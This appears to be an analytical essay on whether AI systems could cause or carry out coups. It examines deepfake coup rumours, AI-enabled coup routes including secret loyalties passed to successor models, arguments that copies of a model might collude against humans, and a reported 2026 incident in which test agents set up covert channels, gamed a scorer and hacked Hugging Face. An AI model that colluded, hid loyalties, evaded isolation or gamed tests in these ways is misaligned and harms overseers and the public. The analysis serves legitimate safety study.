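In Côte d'Ivoire, a rumour of a coup grew out of a call for one. On 19 May 2025 Harouna Sawadogo, a pro-government activist in Burkina Faso, told his TikTok followers that Ivorian soldiers should rise up. An hour later he posted a video declaring that a coup was under way, with President Alassane Ouattara's picture over footage of gunfire from fighting between India and Pakistan. These were the earliest popular posts the BBC could find, according to its article *Why 'pan-Africanist' influencers pushed rumours of a coup* (2025). YouTube reports, some AI-generated and others read by real presenters, then drew millions of views.

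There are no credible reports that any Ivorian unit moved. BusinessDay reported that Ouattara chaired a cabinet meeting on 21 May, and a journalist who had just been at the presidential palace told the fact-checkers at Dubawa that she had seen no tanks. The government's cybersecurity agency blamed a coordinated disinformation campaign. The BBC found no evidence that Russia or the authorities in Burkina Faso were responsible, although people based in Burkina Faso spread the claims.

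The French case began on 9 December 2025, when a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso who wanted to make money from advertising posted an AI-generated news report of a coup in France to TikTok and, shortly afterwards, to Facebook. The video earned him seven euros. *Burkinabe teen behind viral French 'coup' video has no regrets*, an AFP report carried by Modern Ghana, reported more than 12 million views, and later counts were higher.

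President Macron said that an African head of state had written to him in alarm. Macron asked Facebook to remove the video, and Facebook replied that the video did not violate its rules. He accused the company of endangering democracies and called for laws letting authorities remove false information that clearly threatens public safety. According to Heise's *Fake news about coup*, the teenager deleted the video himself shortly after Le Monde called him.

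No French unit acted, but the video would have been a poor announcement even in an army full of plotters. Euronews' *Ein Putsch in Frankreich?* (2025) quotes its reporter citing unofficial information about an unnamed colonel. Nobody in the video spoke for the plotters or told soldiers that their comrades had joined.

These two cases therefore show only that a false report cannot easily create a coup where no one in the army is ready to start one. People are also much easier to fool at a distance, since a foreign president had to ask what was happening in Paris, while an officer stationed there could check by looking outside.

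The BBC cites the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, part of the US Department of Defense, as saying that networks linked to Russia's Wagner Group tried to spark false rumours of a coup in Niger in 2023. Soldiers did overthrow the president that July, but the commander of the presidential guard led them, so the rumours need not have played any part.

### Forged commanders

In March 2022 a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainian troops to lay down their arms. Hackers also put the message in the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24, according to Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022). Ukrainian forces kept fighting. Fortune (2022) quoted John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates digital threats, as saying that the fake was unconvincing and that Zelensky could reply quickly.

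In June 2023 hackers got much closer to a real broadcast. Several Russian radio and television stations near the Ukrainian border carried a forged address in which President Putin appeared to announce an invasion, martial law and a general evacuation. One station said the intrusion lasted about 40 minutes, according to DW's *Russian TV and radio stations hacked with fake Putin message* (2023). Local officials and the Kremlin soon said the address was false. Listeners would have known that their neighbours were hearing it too, but garrisons elsewhere in Russia could not have heard it on those stations.

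The best test so far of whether a faked video of a general can move troops came on 7 November 2023, when a video on the messaging app Telegram appeared to show General Valery Zaluzhny, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, calling on his soldiers to disobey orders and march on Kyiv. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, called it a high-quality fake. The forgers picked a good moment, because a member of parliament had written that evening that the defence minister wanted Zaluzhny dismissed, though the member deleted the claim twenty minutes later. The Kyiv Post reported that a second video appeared within six hours, in which the fake Zaluzhny complained that the media had called the first one a deepfake, as he had expected.

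No Ukrainian troops marched on Kyiv in response to the fake video of Zaluzhny. He had as much standing as anyone in the army, but the video came from channels unconnected to him, and he could contradict it. According to RBC-Ukraine, the military told people to check whether an official source had published the video.

On 18 January 2026, during nationwide unrest in Iran, hackers interrupted state television's satellite broadcasts with real footage of the exiled crown prince, Reza Pahlavi, appealing to the armed forces (Blackburn, 2026). Black Country Radio reported that the broadcast also claimed, without evidence, that others had laid down their weapons and sworn allegiance to the people. This is close to what Singh says plotters should announce. The government survived, but that may be because Pahlavi was abroad and many of the men he addressed had reason to fear the other side, since the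 unrest was already Iran's deadliest in decades.

A forger can also fake followers instead of a leader. UNN's *russian deepfake* describes a video in which Ukrainian servicemen appeared to call for the overthrow of the state. The purpose of such a video would be to persuade a soldier that his comrades had already decided to rebel.

In these cases, the forger either imitated a trusted speaker on a channel that few officers trusted, or held a trusted channel for a short time before someone contradicted him. A harder test would be a forged general speaking on the channel every officer was watching while the real general could not reply. Denial is less effective when a ruler is ill or missing, as Gabon's government found when it released a genuine video to show that Bongo was well.

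### When everyone knows that forgery is cheap

Each forgery gives officers a reason to doubt later announcements, including genuine ones. Suppose an officer sees a video of the army chief saying that he has taken power. When forgery was difficult, the officer might have put the chance of a real announcement on any given night at 1 in 1,000 and the chance of a convincing fake at 1 in 10,000, which would make the video about 91% likely to be real. If the chance of a convincing fake rises to 1 in 100, the same video is about 9% likely to be real.

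Forgeries seem to be getting more common. In January 2026 the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2026) reported that AI-generated disinformation had hit a new record. Fakes are also hard to detect. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, found that listeners took a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, not much better than guessing. An officer would therefore have to judge a message by where it came from and how common fakes are.

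Officers, like the two colonels, may act on a forged broadcast even if none of them believes it. A public warning shows each officer that his colleagues doubt the message too, so it protects an army better than training each officer to spot fakes.

People may also dismiss genuine footage. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested this in survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely called a real scandal misinformation gained support when the evidence was a written report, but mostly did not when it was video. The false claims did not reduce general trust in the media. This is some evidence that people still trust video more than text, but the experiments predate the point when convincing AI video became easy to make.

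Politicians now have more opportunities to cast such doubt. *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that after riots in France on 17 October 2026, Macron accused foreign political leaders of amplifying AI-generated images but did not say which images he meant. Some of the circulating footage showed real violence. Ten months earlier, he had complained, with good reason, about a fake that targeted him.

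If officers stop believing broadcasts, plotters would find it harder to announce a victory, and a ruler would find it harder to prove that he is alive and free, as Erdoğan did by video call in 2016. Control of buildings and troops would then matter more, because an officer can see a tank outside his barracks. Coups would become more like the short battles that Luttwak describes, which would put an AI with good forgeries and no soldiers at a disadvantage.

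### How armies check an order

Armed forces normally act on orders that come down a chain of command, through channels the recipient already uses, rather than on a face or a voice alone. Important orders usually carry some proof of origin that sender and recipient agreed on beforehand, and a commander who has doubts can ask his superior by another route. An outsider with a convincing video therefore has little chance of getting a unit to move as if it had received an order.

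But in a coup an officer needs to know more than who sent the order. He may confirm that it came from the chief of staff without learning whether the chief of staff has joined the plotters or whether other units will obey him. He also can't learn from a private check what his colleagues have found out, and the check works only if someone answers. The Beninese lieutenant colonel who congratulated the leader of the 2025 coup attempt said that he had first phoned two generals without success.

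A misaligned AI would therefore be more dangerous if an army used it to pass on or verify orders than if it made fake videos. Officers would already trust the channel, so the AI would not have to imitate anyone's face.

### Radio and the internet

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has written about Singh's theory, predicts that radio will remain important for coups in developing countries, even though it is no longer most people's main source of news. The internet can carry much more information, and faster, but he thinks radio is better at creating common knowledge, partly because of limitations such as its small, fixed number of channels.

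When officers all listen to one national radio station, plotters who seize it are, for a while, the only ones who can speak on it. If officers are instead spread evenly over twenty online feeds, an officer has only a 5% chance of following the same feed as a given colleague, and a rival can publish a denial on any of the other nineteen.

Some online sources may have the same advantage. A government has few official accounts, and officers might all check them in a crisis, so control of those accounts could matter as much as control of the station once did. Plotters still targeted broadcasters in Gabon in 2019 and in Benin in 2025, but they may only have been copying earlier coups. If plotters won through social media while the government kept control of radio and television, that would be strong evidence against Ngo's prediction.

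His prediction matters because an AI would find it easiest to publish on the internet. If he is right, the AI would have to break into a broadcaster to create the shared expectation a coup needs, and stay there long enough for officers to act.

### Starting confusion and directing it

A believable lie could make officers unsure who is in charge, but a coup also needs them to settle on a particular new government. Soldiers who believed a forged general would soon want to know where to go, whom to arrest and who would pay them. Each answer would give someone another chance to expose the forgery. If each forged message has an 80% chance of going unexposed, the chance of getting through five in a row is about 33%, and through ten about 11%. An AI could answer thousands of callers in the general's voice, but a single officer who reached the real general could start spreading the truth.

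Many false coup stories seem to have been meant only to cause confusion. The Kennan Institute describes Russian propaganda that invented a confrontation between Zelensky and his commanders, and says its purpose was to weaken trust in the Ukrainian authorities and reduce foreign support. Such a story can succeed even if no soldiers change sides.

Confusion helps whoever already has people ready to act. Plotters with a few loyal battalions could gain from an hour in which other commanders did not know whom to believe, so an AI that caused such confusion might decide the outcome of a coup that somebody else had started. The AI would then depend on the winners, as an adviser depends on his patron. A ruler could also gain by treating a fake coup as proof of a plot and purging officers he distrusted.

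It is also easier to persuade an army to hold back than to follow a new leader. Yeltsin's allies did not need the Soviet army to fight for him, because the coup would fail if enough people hesitated. A misaligned AI that only wanted the armed forces to do nothing for a few hours might succeed with claims that could never persuade soldiers to follow it. How much it gained would depend on what it could do in those hours without the soldiers' help.

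## The case that armed machines would need no persuading

An AI that controlled armed machines could do a great deal in those few hours. The accounts of coups so far assume that people hold the weapons and that each can refuse, desert or wait to see who wins. An armed drone has no career or comrades to protect. If it carries out whatever its controller orders, nobody has to persuade it, so the coordination problem should shrink as machines replace soldiers.

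### How much persuasion machines would save

The global game gives a rough figure for this. In the earlier example, the coup needed 40% of the officers, but they would join only if 25% were enough. Now suppose the plotters control machines that make up 20% of the army's strength, and every officer knows it. The plotters need another 20% from the people, who make up the remaining 80%, so a quarter of the people is enough. That just meets the officers' condition for joining, although the machines supply only half the force the coup needs. If the machines made up 40% of the army's strength, nobody would have to join.

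Machines on the ruler's side have the opposite effect. If he controls that fifth, the plotters need 40 points from the remaining 80, or half of the people. Automation therefore helps whoever controls the machines and makes a coup harder for everyone else.

As long as people hold most of the weapons, the plotters still need many of them to stand aside. Soldiers who dread bloodshed within the army may resist a machine force more readily than a rebel battalion, because shooting at robots kills no comrades. In the game between the loyalist and the sympathiser, cutting each man's loss in a split from 10 to 1 raises the loyalist's threshold for backing the coup from 52% to 60%. But machines would also fire on soldiers without hesitating, which makes resistance more dangerous. No coup has yet shown which effect is stronger.

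### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, gives the fullest account of how AI could remove the need for persuasion. Davidson and colleagues consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts in skills such as weapons design, strategic planning and cyber attack. They think the most likely plotters are heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

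The argument begins with the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and workers to keep the economy going. This gives all of these people some power over the ruler. AI that could do their jobs would take that power away.

The first route is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. A head of state could push for military systems that put his commands above the law. Davidson and colleagues expect armed forces to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but think that competition with other countries could easily lead them to rush. Loyal AI in civilian offices would also help a ruler watch and censor his opponents, and could keep the state running through a general strike.

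In Syria, Asad had too few fellow Alawites to fill an army, but a ruler with loyal machines could have as many soldiers as he could build.

The second route is hidden loyalty. An AI system might appear to serve the public while secretly working for one person. The head of an AI company could tell the systems that do its research to build this loyalty into their successors, and each generation could pass it on until armed forces bought one of these systems. No other human would need to know. Davidson and colleagues cite experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, as evidence that this is possible. But researchers planted those goals on purpose and did not have to get them past a military buyer's tests, so the experiments are weak evidence that a hidden loyalty would reach the battlefield.

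The third route is exclusive access. If AI begins to improve itself, one project could pull far ahead of its rivals, and a few people inside it might be able to use millions of copies of the strongest system. They could develop weapons without employing anyone who might expose them, or hack into the armed forces' existing robots. Hacking would not require anyone to build loyalty into the robots beforehand.

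Davidson and colleagues combine the three routes in a short story set in 2030. Dr Nathan Reeves runs a centralised American AI project and replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. On his AI's advice, he has them make every later system secretly loyal to him, and soon this includes the US military's drones, tanks and communication networks. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

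In the story, military leaders watch helplessly because they cannot countermand the machines. This assumes that the armed forces have kept no independent way to switch the machines off and no other force strong enough to fight them. The story also leaves out what the country's human soldiers do, which decides most coups.

### From a human plotter to an AI acting for itself

The report is about people who use AI to take power, and Filan (2025), in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, introduces Davidson's work the same way. A human plotter supplies the aim, gives the order and takes office afterwards. An AI acting for itself would have no human to do these things.

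An AI relying on armed machines would first need an aim that its developers had not intended and their tests had missed. It would then need control of enough weapons, either because armed forces had installed it in them or because it had hacked into them. If many copies or several different systems ran the weapons, they would have to act together, and they might not. Finally, the AI would need a way to keep the machines working when the people who maintained them objected.

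Davidson and colleagues say that their scenarios largely carry over to AI takeover. That seems most plausible for hidden loyalty. AI systems could each build loyalty to an AI's own aims into the next system just as well as loyalty to a person, and there would be no human plotter for a colleague to report. Open loyalty carries over less well, because a system that faithfully obeyed a leader would leave him in power. An AI with other aims would have to disobey him at some point, and he might still be able to shut it down.

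A reader of the report's online summary feared hackers as much as leaders, because someone who impersonated a trusted person or secretly altered the training code could achieve the same result. A misaligned AI that was good enough at hacking could do this too, even if no army had chosen to use it.

### What reluctant officers did in Seoul

South Korea's martial law of December 2024 is a recent example of the check that machines might remove. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared it on television at 22:27 on 3 December. Although this was a self-coup, he needed armed people to obey him, as any plotter does. He needed them to act quickly because a majority of the National Assembly's 300 members could vote to demand an end to martial law.

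The Constitutional Court later found, in a judgment translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), that Yoon had told the Army Special Warfare Command to break down the doors and drag out the people inside before enough members had arrived to vote. It also found that he telephoned the police chief six times, that the police sealed off the building, and that the defence minister told the counterintelligence commander to find fourteen people, including the Assembly's speaker and party leaders, for possible arrest. Prosecutors also alleged that Yoon told the head of the capital's defence command to get the lawmakers out "even if it means shooting", according to The Korea Times (2024). JURIST's *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers* (2025) reported that Yoon has denied ordering troops to drag lawmakers out.

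Many of the officers who received these orders stalled. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how Colonel Kim Moon-sang, whose approval the helicopters needed to cross Seoul's airspace, refused them three times because the units would not say clearly what the flight was for. His refusals delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes, so they reached the Assembly at 23:40, 82 minutes before the 01:02 vote instead of about two hours before it. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who had been ordered to bring the lawmakers out, told his troops not to cross the bridge to the island where the Assembly stands. At the army's 1st Corps, a legal officer advised that the orders were unlawful, and the corps sent no troops, although others did.

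Some soldiers broke windows to get into the building, but they fired no shots at citizens. Lawmakers climbed walls and broke through the blockade, and their vote forced the cabinet to lift martial law a few hours later. The Constitutional Court found that the quick vote was possible only because the public resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

It is less clear what the special forces commander, Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, did. Three days later he said he had not passed on the order to drag lawmakers out (NPR, 2024), and Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024) quotes him as judging the order "clearly illegal". The Korea Times reported that he halted the troops after field commanders told him they could not proceed. But one of his brigade commanders testified that Kwak phoned him between 00:50 and 01:00 and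 relayed the president's instruction to break down the door, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*. The newspaper also reported that Kwak's chief of staff recalled him repeating that he would go in even if he had to break down the door.

Both accounts could be partly true if Kwak passed the order on and then did not pursue it. If the brigade commander is right, he received the order at most twelve minutes before the vote, so the earlier delays probably mattered more than anything Kwak refused to do.

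Secrecy made it harder for Yoon to use the officers. Kwak says in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *Ex-Commander Kwak refutes Yoon’s ‘warning martial law’ claim* that he had suspected for two days that martial law was coming but told none of his troops. They therefore had to decide what they thought of their orders while carrying them out. The officers in Won's account gave legal and professional reasons for stalling, and none mentioned trying to guess the winner. This fits Singh's view less well than the view that legitimacy decides coups, though officers who expect a trial have good reason to talk about the law.

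Yoon's orders had to pass through many people, any of whom could slow things down. If ten commanders each had an independent 20% chance of stalling, the chance that at least one would stall would be 89%. If a single AI system ran all ten units and had the same 20% chance of refusing an order, the chance of any refusal would be 20%, because all ten units would refuse or obey together. If software had also approved the flights, Colonel Kim could not have held them up.

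### How far armed forces rely on machines

Some weapons, mostly defensive ones, already fire without a person approving each shot. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself once its crew switches it to automatic.

The war in Ukraine has pushed automation much further, but people still make most decisions. On many attack drones, a pilot picks the target and software steers the last stretch in case jamming cuts the radio link. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with ground robots and drones and no infantry. In July 2025, another brigade said Russian soldiers had surrendered to its robots. In both cases, human operators controlled the machines remotely. They could refuse an order, as soldiers can, but a commander needs fewer of them, and they risk much less by obeying.

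AI has also entered command posts. In 2025 NATO bought Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images and other intelligence to help staff officers find and choose targets, which people then approve. That approval can be a weak check. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists in 2024 that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target picked by software, though the Israeli military disputed this. An AI that chose what such officers saw could direct much of an army's force without having the authority to fire.

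US rules leave room for more autonomy. A 2023 Defense Department directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that does not require a person to approve every strike. In February 2026 the department pressed the AI company Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled it a supply chain risk. A supplier can therefore limit how an army uses AI, but a government can punish it for doing so.

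People also charge the batteries, load the explosives, repair the damage, drive the trucks and make the parts. An army that buys thousands of drones needs fewer riflemen but more mechanics. For now, an AI that seized an army's machines would soon need people to keep them running.

### Which kinds of coup-proofing carry over

Rulers have long guarded against coups by dividing their armed forces, and Davidson and colleagues recommend a similar approach for military AI. They want governments to buy it from several providers and ensure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. They want developers to bar their systems from assisting coups, check them for hidden loyalties, protect them against tampering, even by senior executives, and share strong capabilities with several independent parties.

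They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to taking power. But they argue that one person could not easily remove some of them, such as government oversight and terms of service that the software itself enforces. They also think fewer leaders would consider seizing power if no clear opportunity arose.

**Separate suppliers** are the closest match to a parallel army. But the evidence for parallel forces comes from human guards, who De Bruin thinks resist coups to keep their posts. A machine has no post to lose, so its designers would have to specify in advance when it should oppose another automated force, and a mistake could start an unwanted battle.

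**Separate command networks** would give each force its own access keys, software updates and people with authority over it. An intruder who got into one network would still have to break into the others. Separation would probably weaken an automated army more than it weakened Saddam's, because sharing data quickly among many weapons is a large part of why armies automate them.

Rotating officers works by breaking personal ties, which software doesn't have, but rotating the people who hold the access keys would still help. Inspecting machines may work better than using informers to monitor officers, because auditors can copy a model and test it in the same simulated coup a thousand times. These tests help only if the model can't tell them from a real coup.

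**Systems that refuse unlawful orders** would guard against a danger that ordinary coup-proofing makes worse. Coup-proofing protects the ruler, and in Seoul the threat came from the ruler himself. But it is hard to say in advance which orders are unlawful, and a weapon would have seconds or minutes to decide. The Constitutional Court took until April 2025 to rule against Yoon, and a lower court gave him a life sentence in February 2026 (Connor, 2026, *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*). He has appealed, and a ruling is due in January 2027 (Anews, 2026, *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-Premier Han’s 15-year prison sentence*). In Han's case, the Supreme Court called martial law unconstitutional but found it hard to establish whether he, as prime minister, had meant to undermine the constitution, given how urgent the situation was.

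Colonel Kim's example suggests an easier rule. He refused to let helicopters through when nobody would explain their purpose, so he did not have to decide whether martial law was constitutional. Designers could similarly have a system refuse to enter a parliament unless the parliament asked it to, or refuse any order to act inside the country that a second authority had not confirmed. A leader could still try to have the rule removed, but he would need help from engineers, who could expose him.

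Readers of Davidson and colleagues disagreed about how far such refusals should go. One argued that developers should never create a model that follows every instruction, not even for internal use, because anyone who got hold of it could misuse it. Another warned that an AI acting on its own values could not be corrected if those values turned out to be bad, and might take over to enforce them. A system that can only decline an order and report it seems much safer than one that may fight the person who gave it, and refusing to move would have been enough to stop Yoon's troops.

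### Rivals built on the same model

Separate suppliers offer little protection if they all build on the same AI model. Suppose a ruler has three automated forces, and each has a 5% chance of turning against him. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three turn at once is about 1 in 8,000. If all three run on one model with the same flaw, the chance is 1 in 20. Even if the forces are mostly different, a 1% chance of a flaw that affects all three makes a joint failure about 80 times as likely as if their failures were independent.

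Unrelated organisations can fail at the same time because they use the same software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. A hidden loyalty could spread in the same way. Davidson and colleagues note that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. Competing developers may also train on much the same data, or train a new model on a rival's output.

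Human armies share training and habits too, and the Japanese generals of 1936 all deferred to one emperor. But in Seoul, the 1st Corps stayed where it was while other corps sent troops the same night, though their officers had the same training and were under the same law. Copies of one model would be much less likely to respond differently to the same orders.

Governments could measure how different their systems are by giving two rival systems the same deceptive orders and recording which ones each obeyed. If each wrongly obeyed 10% of the orders and their mistakes were independent, both would obey the same bad order about 1% of the time. If both obeyed the same 8% of orders, the second system would add little protection. Such tests would miss a hidden loyalty that only a particular signal could trigger, so low overlap would be weaker evidence that the systems fail independently than high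 overlap would be that they fail together.

### When human consent would stop mattering

Human consent matters as long as people who refuse to cooperate can stop an armed force in time. How quickly a refusal works depends on whose help the force needs. A pilot who refuses to fly a drone stops it at once, but a refusal by mechanics takes much longer. Suppose a force has 1,000 drones and loses 5% of them a day without repairs. It would still have about 490 after two weeks and about 215 after a month. A seizure of power that takes one night would be over long before these losses could stop it, and the machines might then force the mechanics back to work.

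An army could test how much its machines depend on people by having operators, mechanics and suppliers stop work without warning during an exercise, and recording how long the machines could still carry out a mission. If the machines ran for months and could repair and rearm themselves, withholding help would do little to stop them.

Another sign would be if a ruler bought armed machines and stopped spying on his officers and purging them. He would evidently believe he no longer needed their consent, though he could be wrong.

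The clearest evidence would be a night like the one in Seoul in 2024, with officers stalling again but machines clearing the parliament anyway. The parliament would no longer have been protected by the need for human consent. To show that an AI could do this for itself, the machines would also have to keep going after the president ordered them to stop and the people who held the access keys tried to shut them down.

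## The case that AI systems would coordinate with one another

Armed machines that kept going after people tried to stop them would have to act together, so AI systems can face a coordination problem of their own. One AI system can run as thousands of copies at once, and other developers' systems may closely resemble it. If these systems can count on one another more easily than officers can, an AI may already have comrades among them, even if, as the sceptic argued, it has none among soldiers.

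### A conspiracy with few members

Finnveden makes the main argument for this view. The checks that usually stop people from seizing power by force do not reassure him much, since coups and civil wars are common. He thinks these checks would work even less well on AIs, because AIs are far more alike than people are.

An AI company builds most of its systems by adapting a few large, general-purpose base models to particular jobs, and it trains them in similar ways. If one of these systems is misaligned, the others may well share its aims and its readiness to work against people. Systems with different aims may still agree on a plan. A large human conspiracy needs thousands of people, one of whom will probably give it away, but an AI conspiracy may need only a handful of parties, and people often manage to strike deals in groups that small.

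The AIs inside a company would also write its code, guard its computers and train its next models. A misaligned model could use this work to spread its aims to other models, so the group might grow without persuading anyone. Finnveden thinks the similarity between AIs will last because a company can copy software exactly, whereas each human brain grows separately. Good models are also expensive to train, which gives the company a strong reason to reuse them.

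One company might get so far ahead that its systems would need no outside help. If several companies stayed level, their misaligned systems might agree to share power with one another. Finnveden thinks they would more likely than not succeed if such systems were running every one of a handful of leading companies. His first guess is that AIs are somewhat more likely to share values with one another than with humans, so they might help one another even without a deal.

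Finnveden also explains why the deal might exclude people. In his scenario, people own most of the wealth but do little useful work and have no force of their own. They are also easy to tell apart from AIs. Factions forming a coalition need a dividing line that all of them would draw in the same place, and the line between humans and machines is an obvious focal point. He compares this to ethnic persecution.

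An obvious division between groups makes a coalition easier to form, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to form one. Soldiers are easy to tell apart from civilians, yet many armies have obeyed civilians for generations. AI systems could also divide along other obvious lines, such as the company that built them or the country whose army uses them.

### Why copies might not act as one

Critics object that this argument treats a billion copies of a model as a single agent. People make the same mistake when they speak of "the army" overthrowing a government, because its members have to find out whom they can trust. Copies of a model would do different jobs and have different information. They would have to plan in secret, act at the right time and hold power afterwards. They might also gain wealth and influence lawfully, which would give them less reason to risk a coup.

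A conspiracy among many copies of an AI model effectively has few members only if the copies tend to make the same choice. If the model would either always or never report a plot, whatever its situation, then thousands of copies count as one member. But copies work in different circumstances, and their answers vary somewhat by chance. If each copy had a small, independent chance of reporting, the plot could be as likely to leak as one among thousands of people.

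An AI might also gain more by informing on the others than by joining them. Suppose two AIs from different companies have the colonels' payoffs, so each gains 1 if both join a plot and loses 3 if it joins alone. Each can instead report the plot, and people will reward it if the other has joined. With a reward of 0.5, an AI would have to be 86% sure of the other before joining, up from 75% without the reward. With a reward of 2, it would do better to report however sure it was, so both would report and the plot would fail.

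Copies of one model may be harder to turn against one another. Suppose a copy believes there is a 95% chance that the other copy will make the same choice it does. If it joins the plot, it expects to gain 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8. If it reports the plot, the other copy will probably report too, leaving nothing to reward, so it expects only 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. It therefore joins, even though the reward for reporting is twice the gain from the plot. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one copy's choice does not cause the other's. A copy that took the other's choice as fixed would still report.

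Rewards for informing also work only if the AIs trust people to deliver them. Finnveden hopes people would reward an AI that exposed the others, but is unsure they would. If several AIs accused one another at once, people might not be able to tell which was right. He expects that AIs could become so capable that people would understand too little of what the AIs were doing to tell whether a conspiracy existed. Developers could train their systems to report one another, but that would help little if nobody could check the reports.

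### Picking the same option

An officer who joins a coup picks the same side as his colleagues, wants that side to win or at least wants to be on it, and accepts that he may go to prison if it loses. AIs might do any one of these things without the others. Most experiments test only whether AIs pick the same option.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on games in which players must match without communicating. They took the questions from other researchers' experiments with around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had 14 questions with several possible answers. Some players simply picked an answer, others guessed what a partner would pick, and others tried to match a partner. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

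Aharon and colleagues measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. Random answers score about 1. If seven of ten players choose one of four options and one player chooses each of the other three, the score is about 1.9.

The models agreed with one another more than people did when the instruction was simply to pick. Their advantage shrank when they had to guess or coordinate. They stayed competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly did better on the Nottingham ones. This pattern suggests that much of the models' agreement comes from similar habits and little from reasoning about what others will do.

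Longer reasoning did not help and sometimes hurt. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often wrote elaborate justifications and then chose by position, for example by taking the first option in a shuffled list. On the Nottingham questions, models favoured options that were central in some way, while people drew on a wider range of cues, many of them cultural. Telling the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their scores to the human level or above.

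Models from the same family matched one another substantially more than models from different families. This supports Finnveden's claim that a company's systems would behave alike, but it gives less reason to expect rival companies' systems to coordinate without communicating. Those systems could still communicate, which the experiment did not allow.

Players may also have to coordinate when their interests partly conflict. In another of the games, two players divided disks on a board, and whenever both claimed the same disk, each paid a penalty of 20% of its value. GPT-oss-120B, playing against the recorded choices of university students, contested few disks and behaved much like a program designed to cooperate.

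These results suggest that models may be better at matching one another than at predicting what people will find obvious, and an AI would need the second skill to rally officers. Aharon and colleagues also asked models to estimate from maps where 65 missing hikers had been found. Prompting the models to look for focal places cut the average error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres for hikers found near an obvious feature, but by only 11 metres across all cases.

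Models can also build conventions over time. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired copies of a model at random and asked each to choose a name from a list. Pairs were rewarded for matching and penalised for failing to match, and each copy remembered only its own recent rounds. Groups of 24 to 200 copies settled on one name with nobody in charge, and they tended to favour particular names even when individual copies had shown no preference. A committed minority that kept choosing a different name could get the whole group to adopt it, much as a few early movers can in Granovetter's model.

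In all of these games, the players were told to match each other or gained by doing so, and mistakes had little consequence. None of the results shows that the models would choose a common aim on their own or take a serious risk to pursue it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack that nobody had ordered. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and use security flaws, and it had intended the agents, each a running copy of a model, to work in isolation. They found a way to leave messages for one another, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that OpenAI used only internally drove most of the activity.

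OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents later joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the internal model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released.

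Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. An analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found this interest in 97. Only 21 showed signs of wanting to help other agents or return a favour.

The agents' aim came from a problem they shared. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. The 198 tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an approved channel, and it believes they carried this habit over to channels they improvised.

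The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose quickly, from about 20% to more than 90%, after one of them confirmed an important breakthrough. This resembles a coup in which visible success brings in undecided officers. But the success was real, as Luttwak would expect, and the agents had little reason to fear ending up on the losing side.

About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, but they did not necessarily refuse. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out.

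Tens of thousands of agents took part in the tests, so most never used the board. OpenAI found that an agent was more likely to join in if its task was hard and if it had reasoned for longer. Copies of the same model behaved differently depending on their circumstances, as the critics of Finnveden's argument would expect.

The incident doesn't show how much the agents cooperated because they were copies of one model and how much because they faced the same test. Some copies of a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also joined in, but the same company made both models. Researchers could separate these causes by giving copies of one model unrelated tasks, and by giving agents from several companies the same task.

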